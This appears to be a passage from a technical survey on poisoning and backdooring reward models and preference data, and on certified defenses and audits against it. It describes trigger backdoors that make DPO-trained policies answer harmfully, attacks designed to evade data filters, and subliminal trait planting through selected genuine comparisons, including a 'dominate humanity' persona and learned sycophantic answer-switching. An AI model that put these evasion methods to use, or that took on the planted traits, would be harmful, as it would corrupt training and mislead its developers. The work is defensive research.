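| Separate | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 additions or removals |
| Separate | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Shared | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 flips |
| Shared | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 flips |
| Shared | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 flips |

Going from 50 parts to 250 weakened the certificate when the models had separate features, because they became so inaccurate that they agreed less often. With shared features, each model had much less to learn, and adding parts reduced accuracy only slightly.

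Reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they have a similar advantage. But the certificate doesn't cover poison in that shared model. If an attacker had poisoned its earlier training data, as in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, all 50 reward models might share a bias and vote 50 to 0 for the wrong response. That vote would get the strongest possible certificate. Learning shared features from the texts in the preference dataset is also risky, because although it is safe against label flips, an injected response could affect every model.

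A modest loss of accuracy can remove many certificates. If each of 50 models independently had a 70% chance of choosing A, at least 31 would choose it about 92% of the time, which is enough to certify the choice against five malicious annotators. With a 60% chance, that falls to about 45%. Real models aren't independent, because they tend to find the same comparisons difficult, so the developer would probably certify most of the easy comparisons and few of the contested ones.

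Splitting by annotator might reduce agreement further, since each model learns the preferences of only ten people. Each model also gets few comparisons on rare topics. In the earlier example, it would get about eight of the 400 medical comparisons.

It may be impossible to do much better without using data more efficiently. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. By this reasoning, reducing the comparisons a reward model needs from 2,000 to 500 would let the developer tolerate about four times as many poisoned comparisons.

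*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by dividing the data more finely and using each piece to train several models. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this generally requires training several times as many models.

### Counting the flips each model can withstand

EnsembleCert, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method for combining certificates, calculates the fewest label flips that could reverse each model's vote instead of assuming that one is always enough. It then finds the fewest total flips an attacker would need to change the result.

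With a vote of 35 to 15, the attacker has to reverse ten of A's votes to force a tie. The certificate therefore covers one flip fewer than the ten easiest reversals require in total. If each reversal takes one flip, the certificate covers nine flips, as before. If each takes 40, it covers 399. With more than two options, the attacker may also move votes to a third one. EnsembleCert solves this as a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best items within a limit.

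The developer still needs to know how many training labels an attacker must flip to reverse each model's decision. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate this number with ScaLabelCert, which applies to extremely wide networks trained in particular ways. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, ScaLabelCert sorts the labels by how much each contributes to the decision, then flips the largest contributors until the decision changes. No smaller set of flips would change it, so the number is exact for an infinitely wide network, though approximate for a real one.

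In one test on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it certified 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These models had a strong weight penalty. With a weak penalty, a few flips could reverse a model no matter how large its part was, and using more parts improved the certificate.

A single model trained on all the data often did better still. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against as many as 1,000 flips without partitioning, while Levine and Feizi's plain vote certified none beyond 500. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single model still had a certified accuracy near 80% at an attack budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

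The earlier bound for a linear reward leads to a similar conclusion. With λ = 0.1 and all 100,000 comparisons, a choice with a margin of 0.30 and a feature difference of length 0.8 was safe against 1,874 flips. With the same margin, a model trained on 2,000 comparisons is safe against only 37, so reversing its choice takes at least 38. If all 50 models had this margin and voted for A, the attacker would have to reverse 25 of them, and the certificate would cover 25 × 38 − 1 = 949 flips. With 35 votes for A, it would cover 379. Partitioning therefore makes little sense for a linear reward if label flips are the only threat and the penalty is already strong enough to give a useful bound.

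To use EnsembleCert on deep reward models, a developer would need a similar calculation for each network, and ScaLabelCert doesn't cover the logistic loss in the Bradley-Terry model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried Sosnin and colleagues' method, which tracks parameter ranges, raising the number of flips until the proof failed. This improved on the plain vote, but they tested it only on a linear layer over fixed image features, and the calculation was too slow for more than a few parts.

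A simpler option is to replace the logistic loss with least squares. The developer records each label as +1 or −1 and fits a linear reward to the labels with a weight penalty. Every margin is then a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting the labels by their contributions gives the exact number of flips needed to reverse a choice. But the margins are no longer log-odds.

To bound the size of the margin as well as its sign, the developer could use a weighted version of Hammoudeh and Lowd's median certificate. For each model, the developer would need the smallest number of changes that would push its margin past a chosen threshold. The attacker has to push enough models past the threshold to move the median past it, so adding up the smallest of these numbers for that many models gives the certificate.

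This adds little when the developer splits the labels by annotator. In the linear example, one annotator supplies 200 of a part's 2,000 labels, and as few as 38 labels might reverse the model. The attacker may therefore need only one annotator per part, as the plain vote already assumes.

### The cost of running many models

Training 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, takes about as much computing as training one model on all of it. Ghitu and Wicker kept the total number of training steps the same for their 20-part ensembles and their single models. Using an ensemble takes more computing than using a single model, because every model has to process every input. In the tool-calling experiment, producing a response took 0.3 seconds with the original model and 150 seconds with 500 models running one after another on a single GPU. Running them in parallel would cut this to about 0.3 seconds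 but require far more hardware.

They also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation in the earlier ones. This was about six times as fast, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median certificate from 249 examples to 163. Reward models with a completely frozen network would need even less computing to run, since the developer could compute the features once and apply 50 different sets of weights. Fully separate reward models would need 50 times the computing of a single model for every response they score, including those the policy generates during training.

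A developer could avoid this by using the ensemble to label a fixed set of trusted texts, then training a single reward model on those labels. If every label is certified against five malicious annotators, those annotators can't change the new model's training data, so they can't change the model. The attacker may control any labels that aren't certified. Leaving those labels out wouldn't restore the guarantee, because an attack can also change which labels have a large enough vote lead to be kept.

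## Auditing preference data before training

The defenses so far leave the false labels in the data and limit the harm they can do. A developer can also audit the data before training, and delete, correct or review any comparisons that look suspicious. Audits find many careless errors and some attacks. But they also delete honest comparisons, and an attacker who knows how an audit works can often choose false labels that pass it.

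### Deleting comparisons the model fits badly

In the simplest audit, high-loss removal, the developer trains a reward model on all the comparisons, deletes those with the highest loss, and trains again. Wu and colleagues tested a version that deletes 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker can flip, so the developer has to know that number, K.

This filter catches false labels that contradict many similar honest ones. With K at 1,000, the developer would delete 1,500 of the 100,000 comparisons in the hypothetical dataset. But by the earlier estimate, about 16,000 honest labels also disagree with the majority. If the false labels are spread evenly among these, the filter deletes about 88 false labels and 1,412 honest ones.

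A filter that deletes high-loss labels does even worse against a concentrated attack, as does the trimmed fitting by Mandal and colleagues. In the medical example, each of the 300 false labels has a loss of 0.05 after training, while each of the 20 honest labels that go against the target has a loss of 3.0, so the filter would delete the honest ones. To get past the filter, the attacker has to outnumber the honest labels near the target, which they need to do anyway to make the target win.

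Instead, a developer could delete the comparisons with the lowest loss. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on policies trained with DPO. They took 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness and, in some of them, added a trigger to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses, so that the trigger would make the policy give harmful answers.

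The most effective of several ways to choose which comparisons to poison was to train a clean policy first and pick the comparisons it classified with the highest confidence. With 0.5% of the data poisoned this way, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5. When the comparisons were chosen at random, 4% of the data had to be poisoned to reach 3.43. Attacks without a trigger were much harder, and poisoning 25% of the data selectively had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

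They then tested the filters with 5% of the data poisoned. Deleting the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whichever way they had selected it. Deleting the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison selected by confidence but worked poorly against poison selected at random or by gradient direction. The trigger may have made some false labels unusually easy to learn. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell which end of the loss range to delete, and deleting both would remove a fifth of the data.

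### Searching for outliers

Spectral outlier detection takes a model's internal representation of each comparison, finds the direction in which these representations vary most, and deletes the comparisons furthest from the average in that direction. This can expose a backdoor in an image classifier if the trigger gives all the poisoned images a strong feature in common.

When poison is rare, the method finds the feature shared by the poisoned records only if that feature is very strong. Shifting a fraction f of the records by a distance s in one direction adds f(1 − f)s² to the variance in that direction. With 1% poison, s may have to be about ten times the standard deviation of the clean data's most variable direction before the poison determines which direction the method finds. An informed attacker can therefore evade the method by keeping the shared feature weaker than that.

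Label flips are even harder to find this way. In a linear reward model, flipping a label reverses the feature difference without changing its length, so the comparison's score hardly changes unless the average feature difference is large. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoned comparisons didn't stand out in the spectral test even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked well.

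They also tested a gradient-based defense from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which assumes that effective poison has unusual gradients early in training. They sorted the comparisons into five or ten clusters by gradient. The only clusters that were mostly poison contained one to five comparisons, so deleting them would have made little difference.

Meta-Sift repeatedly trains and evaluates models to find a clean subset of the data. It looks for a subset whose patterns predict the remaining records poorly, on the theory that the remainder contains the poison. An attacker can weaken this signal by making false labels agree with some honest ones, such as the preferences of a minority of annotators. Like the other outlier methods, Meta-Sift may also discard honest comparisons about rare topics or from people with unusual tastes.

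Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much an attacker gains from knowing the filter. They tested five filters on linear classifiers, including versions of the loss and spectral methods and one that deletes any record far from its five nearest neighbors. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters. They then designed new attacks using the filters as constraints. With the filters in use, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

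One of their methods was to put many poisoned records close together. Six near-copies are one another's nearest neighbors, so the neighbor filter doesn't flag any of them. They injected records into classification datasets, and an attacker who can only flip preference labels has less freedom to place texts. But flipping many labels on similar responses has much the same effect, and the distance-based attack by Wu and colleagues was already based on this.

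### Randomizing the labels with ALIBI

ALIBI adds random noise to every label instead of trying to identify false ones, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original label from the noisy one and the model's current prediction. The noise provides differential privacy for labels, which means changing one label can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^ε. Adding more noise makes ε smaller and the privacy stronger.

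This worst-case guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker flips more labels. For K flips, the factor is e^(Kε), so keeping it below 2 for 1,000 flips would require ε below 0.0007. At that ε, the simplest scheme of this kind, which reverses labels at random, would leave 50.02% of the labels correct. Practical settings use much less noise, so they can't give a useful guarantee against an attack of this size.

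The attacker can't predict the noise ALIBI adds to the labels, so they may need to flip more labels to get a reliable result. ALIBI keeps all the honest comparisons, but the noise makes each one less informative.

### How the filters did against preference attacks

Wu and colleagues tested ALIBI, Meta-Sift, high-loss removal and spectral outlier detection on poisoned reward models. The table summarizes the results for every method except Meta-Sift.

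| Domain | High-loss removal | Spectral detection | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, 0.3% flipped | Little effect | Little effect | No useful effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on Hopper and Walker, but not Reacher |
| Atari games | Usually similar to ALIBI | Generally ineffective | The best of the three, but limited |
| Product reviews, 10% flipped | Not very effective | Not very effective | Cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

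The chatbot test left out Meta-Sift because repeatedly training a large model would have taken too much compute. The paper concluded that none of the four defenses was consistently effective.

The failure on the chatbot data is the most worrying for language model developers because it happened at the smallest budget. ALIBI did much better on the reviews, but a 60% promotion rate is still a serious failure.

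These results may also overstate how well the defenses work, because Wu and colleagues chose the attacks that worked best on undefended models and didn't redesign them to get past each defense.

### Comparing the data with a small trusted set

A developer who has a few comparisons from trusted people can check which training comparisons push the model away from them. An influence function estimates this without retraining. It scores each training comparison by

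−(gradient of the trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the comparison's loss),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means that giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores could identify flipped labels, using reward models trained on 15,000 comparisons. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers and computed the scores using 2,629 trusted comparisons in which people preferred a concise answer. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favor flattery and used 171 trusted comparisons. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The other scoring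 methods they tried reached about 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

They then applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged the label wrong in 47 of the 100 highest-scoring comparisons, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The method is useful for finding errors, but 38 of the 100 high-scoring labels were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting all of them would have discarded a lot of honest data.

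The method looks less effective when false labels are rare. Suppose it ranks a false label above an honest one 80% of the time in the hypothetical dataset, and the scores for false and honest labels follow bell curves with the same spread. A score cutoff that deletes the top 5% of honest labels, about 4,950, would remove only about 325 of the 1,000 false ones. A cutoff low enough to remove 800 false labels would also delete about 36,000 honest ones.

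In these experiments, 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the bias, provided they resembled the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. This suggests that an attacker who knows which subjects the trusted set covers has to give up any effect on those subjects but can target others. If the trusted comparisons are about medicine, for example, the attacker can target financial advice instead.

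A successful attack can also make its own comparisons harder to detect with this method. In the medical example, the poisoned model already fits the false labels, so each one's gradient has only about 5% of its maximum strength. An influence score estimates the effect of deleting one comparison at a time, and deleting one false label would change very little because the other 299 would remain.

Using the trusted set to test for the attack's effect may be easier, since the medical attack cut accuracy on the relevant comparisons from 80% to 20%. The test would show the developer that something was wrong with that topic, but not which labels had caused it. For 100,000 comparisons, Min, Lee and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to process the training gradients and then 92 seconds to calculate the influence scores. A developer could therefore check a separate trusted set for each topic of concern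 with little extra computing time.

As with the experts in Jha's study, deleting every comparison that conflicts with the trusted set would also remove sincere opinions.

### Patterns of agreement between annotators

If several people label each comparison, the developer can look for annotators who often disagree with the rest. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight crowdworkers labeled each Reddit post by its attitude to Brexit. Some workers answered without reading the posts, although they had completed at least 1,000 tasks on the platform with an approval rate of 98% or more. The researchers removed the labels of anyone who matched the majority of the other seven on fewer than 25% of posts, then had the posts labeled again.

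This 25% threshold is too low for preference comparisons. There were three possible labels for attitudes to Brexit, but a preference comparison has only two, so an annotator who guessed would match the majority half the time and would not be caught. The threshold would still catch an annotator who reversed every label.

Suppose honest annotators match the majority view 84% of the time, and the developer dismisses anyone below 76%. With 200 comparisons each, about one honest annotator in 700 would fall below this line by chance. A malicious annotator who reversed 18 labels would avoid dismissal about 74% of the time, so an average of about 13 false labels would survive. Reversing more or fewer labels would not noticeably raise that average. An attacker who wanted 1,000 false labels to survive would need about 75 annotators, compared with five without this check.

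The calculation assumes that the attacker reverses labels regardless of how contested the comparisons are. An annotator who lies only when honest annotators are evenly split keeps the same agreement rate, and the same score on gold questions. The check therefore makes a broad attack much harder but does little to stop one aimed at contested subjects. It also requires several labels per comparison, and the hypothetical dataset has only one.

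Developers sometimes check whether annotators are consistent with themselves, but removing those who fail could exclude many honest people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often annotators gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The typical annotator did this on 56% of their similar pairs in one dataset and 37% in another. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

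In the second dataset, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators tended to judge prompts as more harmful, so the filter shifted verdicts toward "harmful". An attacker who controls 1% of the labels might struggle to change as many verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

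Agreement checks need a record of who supplied each label, which public datasets don't reliably include (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). These checks also can't detect a bias that most annotators share.

### Comparing each label with its neighbors

Another approach compares labels on similar prompts. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF by finding the 15 most similar prompts for each one. They asked a language model how likely the recorded label was, then asked again after showing it one of the similar comparisons as an example. A label that became much less likely with the examples might contradict the labels on similar prompts. They also flagged labels that the model found very unlikely until it saw an example.

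One audit flagged the 8,500 most unusual comparisons and had another language model judge each one against the neighbor that contradicted it most. The judge identified 3,873 flawed comparisons in total. It found flaws in 32.4% of the flagged comparisons, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. Filters that score each comparison in isolation missed over 99% of the flawed comparisons that had looked normal to the judge until it saw their neighbors. The scoring took 9.7 hours on a single GPU.

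Deleting nearly all the flagged comparisons without using the judge's ratings was wasteful, since the judge rated 4,969 of the 8,344 deleted pairs as consistent. It still raised the test accuracy of a model trained with DPO from 68.45% to 68.79%. Correcting the reversed labels and deleting only the pairs that were faulty in both directions raised it to 68.96%. These are small gains from one training run each. The judge's ratings were also uncertain. When Song and colleagues gave the test-set pairs to language models from three companies, all three verdicts matched on only 48% of them.

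The audit looked for existing errors rather than a deliberate attack, and the two can behave very differently. After training, the model agreed with only 41% of the labels the judge had marked wrong, compared with 71% of the clean ones. The model had mostly not learned the isolated errors. An attack succeeds only if the model learns the false labels, so they have to reinforce one another.

An informed attacker would flip most of the labels in a neighborhood, as in the medical example, so that the remaining honest labels look like the contradictions. The judge might still notice that the flipped labels around them were wrong, which would warn the developer. An attacker who can inject comparisons could also write prompts isolated enough to escape deletion, because Song and colleagues exempted the 1.5% most isolated prompts to avoid deleting rare but legitimate subjects.

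### Inspecting the reward model's internal features

*SAFER* shows that the same information can help an auditor or an attacker. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 16,384 features, it selects 32 related to safety. It then scores each comparison by how much more strongly the preferred response activates the safe features than the rejected response does, and how much less strongly it activates the unsafe ones.

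The attack flipped the labels on the highest-scoring comparisons, while the cleaning step deleted the lowest-scoring ones. The table gives the accuracy of models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a standard test of reward models.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Flip the top-scoring 0.5% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
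| Flip the top-scoring 5% | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |
| Flip a random 5% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Delete the lowest-scoring 4% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 90.9% |

Flipping the top-scoring 5% cut safety accuracy by about 20 points without reducing chat accuracy, so a developer who tested only for chat quality would have missed the attack. The gains from cleaning were much smaller than the losses from poisoning. Safety accuracy peaked when the researchers deleted 4% of the data, and they attribute the lower scores after further deletion to the loss of rare but informative comparisons.

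The scores should detect this attack well, because flipping a label reverses the sign of the comparison's score. The flipped comparisons would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where the cleaning step deletes them. But the cleaning tests used the original data, not a poisoned dataset, and the features would have to come from a model the attacker hadn't influenced. An informed attacker could also avoid detection by flipping comparisons with scores near zero, though these flips would be less effective, or by targeting something the 32 features don't represent, such as a brand preference.

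### What a random check can find

An attacker can't arrange to avoid a check if the developer chooses the comparisons at random afterwards. Suppose the developer inspects n of N comparisons, K of which are poisoned, and recognizes a poisoned one with probability p. The chance that all the poison escapes is about

(1 − pK/N)^n.

The table gives this chance for 500 inspections in the hypothetical dataset.

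| Chance of recognizing a poisoned comparison | 1,000 poisoned | 300 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 22% |
| 10% | 61% | 86% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% |

If auditors recognize every poisoned comparison they inspect, a set of 1,000 has almost no chance of going entirely undetected. If they recognize only one in ten, the whole set goes undetected about 60% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 inspections. The 300 flipped comparisons in the medical attack are harder to find, even if auditors recognize every one they inspect.

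The main difficulty with auditing preference labels is recognizing the poisoned ones. Among 500 random comparisons, only about five would be poisoned. Honest labels go against the majority about 16% of the time, so reviewers would probably disagree with about 80 labels even in clean data, and chance could easily make that 72 or 88. The poison would add about three disagreements. Reviewers who only ask whether they agree with each label therefore have almost no chance of noticing the attack. They need other evidence, such as a log showing that someone changed the label.

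### Measuring an audit by what it costs the attacker

A detection rate describes one attack, but the attacker can switch to another. A more useful measure is how many more false labels an attacker has to supply once they know about the audit. If they need R false labels to survive the audit and a fraction s of those they submit pass, they have to supply R/s.

Without low-loss removal, for example, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 0.5% of the data when they selected comparisons by confidence. If the filter catches 60% of this poison however much the attacker adds, the attacker can compensate by poisoning 1.25%. Switching to random selection would avoid the filter, but that takes about 4%. Keeping the same attack therefore requires less poison, so the filter multiplies the amount the attacker needs by about 2.5, while the developer loses 10% of the data.

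The developer should judge the audit by the cheapest way past it that anyone can find. If each account costs $10, the agreement check raises the cost of a broad attack from $50 to about $750, but an attack on comparisons that split annotators evenly still costs $50.

Random inspection also puts an attacker at risk of discovery. If inspectors check 500 comparisons and recognize every poisoned one they see, an attacker who will accept no more than a 10% chance of discovery can poison only about 21 comparisons. If inspectors recognize one in ten of the poisoned comparisons they see, the attacker can poison about 210. This risk matters more to an annotator who could lose a job than to someone using disposable accounts.

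Keeping the model secret might also make poisoning harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most useful comparisons to poison differed between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. But an attacker who doesn't know the model can still pick comparisons at random, so secrecy can't make poisoning harder than it is with random selection.

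### When an audit justifies a lower K

An audit that catches 90% of the false labels from a published attack does not justify reducing K from 1,000 to 100, even though that would make every bound that depends on K much tighter. K has to cover the worst attack that five malicious annotators could carry out, and they may choose 1,000 labels that all pass the audit. The filters tested by Koh and colleagues stopped every older attack but failed against attacks designed to evade them.

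Filtering can loosen the bound on an attacker's influence. For a linear reward with λ = 0.1, 1,000 flips can move the weights by at most 0.2. If the developer first deletes the 1,500 comparisons with the highest loss, the flips can also change which comparisons are deleted. In the worst case, the filter removes 1,500 comparisons it would have kept without the flips and keeps the 1,500 it would have removed, which, together with the flips themselves, raises the limit to about 0.81. The developer can avoid most of this increase by judging each comparison separately with a fixed model that the attacker couldn't influence, because 1,000 flips can then change at most 1,000 of the filter's decisions.

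To justify a lower K, the developer needs evidence that applies to every false label the attacker could supply. For example, if five malicious annotators supplied 1,000 labels and trusted staff replaced exactly half of each annotator's labels, the five would control only 500, whichever ones they had falsified. Signed records would let the developer stop counting later edits to the file, but it would still have to count labels from bribed annotators.

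Records of how a label was made can serve a similar purpose when an AI system does the labeling. Lyu (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, describes a method in which a language model classifies properties of the prompt and responses, and fixed rules turn these into a preference. Anyone can recalculate the label from the stored properties and see whether it matches the recorded one. The properties could still be wrong, and Lyu says they need separate checks. An attacker who controls the language model could therefore produce false labels with consistent records.

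A random check can also support a lower K if the developer knows the minimum chance of recognizing a false label. When n inspections find none, the developer can be 95% confident that the number of false labels is at most about

3N / (np).

With 500 inspections and perfect recognition, the limit is 600, which is lower than the original K. If inspectors recognize only one in ten false labels, the limit is 6,000 and the developer has no reason to reduce K. Lowering the limit to 500 at that rate would take 6,000 inspections with no false labels found. The value of p also has to hold for the false labels that are hardest to recognize, because an informed attacker would use those. For a bribed annotator's vote on an evenly contested comparison, p may be close to zero.

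## Looking for bias hidden in ordinary comparisons

An attacker who controls which comparisons the developer trains on can bias a model using only genuine ones. Audits search for false comparisons, but they would find none in this dataset because the prompts, responses and labels are all genuine.

### Selecting comparisons that lean the same way

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced a method for doing this called logit-linear selection. The attacker starts with a system prompt, an instruction placed before a conversation, that describes the trait they want, such as a love of owls. They then use a language model to score every comparison in an existing dataset. With the system prompt in place, they calculate

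log P(preferred response) − log P(rejected response),

and subtract the same quantity calculated without it. A high score means that the instruction makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring comparisons and discards the rest, without changing any text or label. A model trained on the selection behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction.

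The explanation relies on the log-probability of a response being approximately the dot product of two vectors, one that depends on the system prompt and one that depends on the user's prompt and the response. Vectors with about 10,000 entries give a good approximation. Adding an instruction therefore shifts the first vector in a fixed direction, and a comparison's score measures how far the difference between its two responses' vectors points in that direction. In lecture notes on the work, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that training mainly moves the model's own vector and leaves the response vectors roughly unchanged.

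Most comparisons have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all point slightly toward or away from the owl direction. Suppose every feature difference in the hypothetical dataset has length 1, and its component in the owl direction follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. In 10,000 comparisons chosen at random, these components nearly cancel, and their total is typically within about 5 of zero. The 10,000 comparisons with the largest components average 0.088 and total about 877.

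In a linear reward model with λ = 0.1, training on that selection gives the owl direction a weight of roughly 0.4, if nothing else in the data affects it. An answer that praises owls might differ from a plain answer by one unit in this direction, so its margin over the plain answer would rise by about 0.4. By the earlier bound, flipping 1,000 of the original 100,000 labels could raise the margin by at most 0.1.

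Aden-Ali and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that DPO on the selected comparisons changes the model's probabilities in a way that correlates with the effect of the system prompt. The theorem doesn't determine how often the trait will appear in the model's answers.

### Experiments, and transfer between models

The experiments used Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training assistants. Shetty (2026), one of the paper's authors, explains in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* that the researchers scored the comparisons with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, kept the top 10% and removed any directly related to the trait they wanted to create. For example, they removed every example that mentioned elephants when creating a love of elephants, and used only English examples when training a model to answer in a foreign language.

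They then asked the trained models general questions without the system prompt. One model compared large unexpected bills to an "elephant in the bushes" when asked about personal finances. The method also produced answers in other languages and a persona that expressed a desire to dominate humanity.

Aden-Ali and colleagues report that their selected comparisons affect models with different architectures, whereas earlier hidden signals mostly didn't transfer between model families. In the original work on subliminal learning, a model with a favorite animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquired the same favorite. Anthropic found that this didn't work reliably when the two models were built on different base models.

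Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, confirmed this with a smaller scoring model. They used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs for either sycophancy or misalignment. Compared with training on random pairs, DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in that model and in four others, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which model the developer will train. All five are fairly small open models, though, and Syla and Li expect transfer only when two models represent responses in similar ways.

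### A judge's preference passed on through number lists

An AI judge can also pass on a preference when it chooses between texts that have nothing to do with that preference. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. One copy, the student, wrote five continuations for each of many number lists. The other, the judge, had a system prompt stating that it loved a particular animal.

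The researchers calculated how much the animal prompt raised the judge's probability for each continuation. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these comparisons with DPO. Finally, they asked the student to choose a favorite from five animals.

As checks, a control model learned from a judge with a neutral prompt, and another model learned from the biased judge's labels in reverse. The table shows how often, over 50 versions of the question, each model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the control model did. 50% would mean no difference.

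| Judge's favorite | Trained on the judge's labels | Trained on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

Reversing the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions. For pandas, the models trained on original and reversed labels hardly differed when compared directly. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's initial bias toward pandas was weaker. They also emphasize that a second round of training can strengthen the signal, but this happened consistently only when they trained on the preferred continuations alone. With DPO, the gap between the original and reversed labels shrank for all three animals.

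The paper describes each comparison as carrying one bit of information, but the judge's scores also determined which two of the five continuations were compared. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five continuations, or about 4.3 bits. Much of the effect may therefore come from selecting the texts.

A further test fits this explanation. The judge saw only two continuations and stated its choice, as AI judges usually do. When only a system prompt made the judge biased, the model trained on its labels favored the animal more than the reversed-label model did on just 0% to 34% of questions, the opposite of the intended effect. When the judge had also been trained to favor the animal, the figure was 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The test changed both how the judge expressed its choice and how many texts it could choose from, so it doesn't show which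 change mattered more.

No list of random numbers is a better answer than another, so none of these labels is false in the usual sense, and reviewers could read all 30,000 comparisons without finding one to correct.

### A bias that nobody planted

Similar effects can arise by accident. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the public training process for OLMo-3-7B. When they objected to the model's correct answers to factual questions, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

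The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behavior. Only 4% of the comparisons involved conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 comparisons. The main cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in to a user's objection. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels reversed produced 0.6%.

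The researchers then trained 15 models using responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Training on the preferred responses alone had less than half the effect.

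Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the comparisons that a usually reliable method had linked most strongly to sycophancy, but this had little effect. Logit-linear selection worked on Tulu 2.5, but in the half of the data written by the two Qwen models, it failed to find a subset meaningfully more sycophantic than a random sample of that half. If nearly every comparison leans the same way by a similar amount, no small group is responsible for the bias, and removing or selecting particular comparisons changes little.

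### Searching for a prompt that describes the data

A developer who can't find the bias in individual comparisons can look for it in the whole dataset. SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, does this by searching for a system prompt that would make an untrained model fit the data better. If a prompt about loving cats makes the recorded preferences more probable, a model trained on the data may learn to love cats.

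Searching directly through possible sentences is very hard, so SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that takes the place of words. It adjusts these vectors to reduce the training loss while leaving the model unchanged. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which often turns the vectors into readable text. Because the model sometimes gives a generic reply, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 64 next sentences, measures the loss on 256 training examples and keeps the four best prompts.

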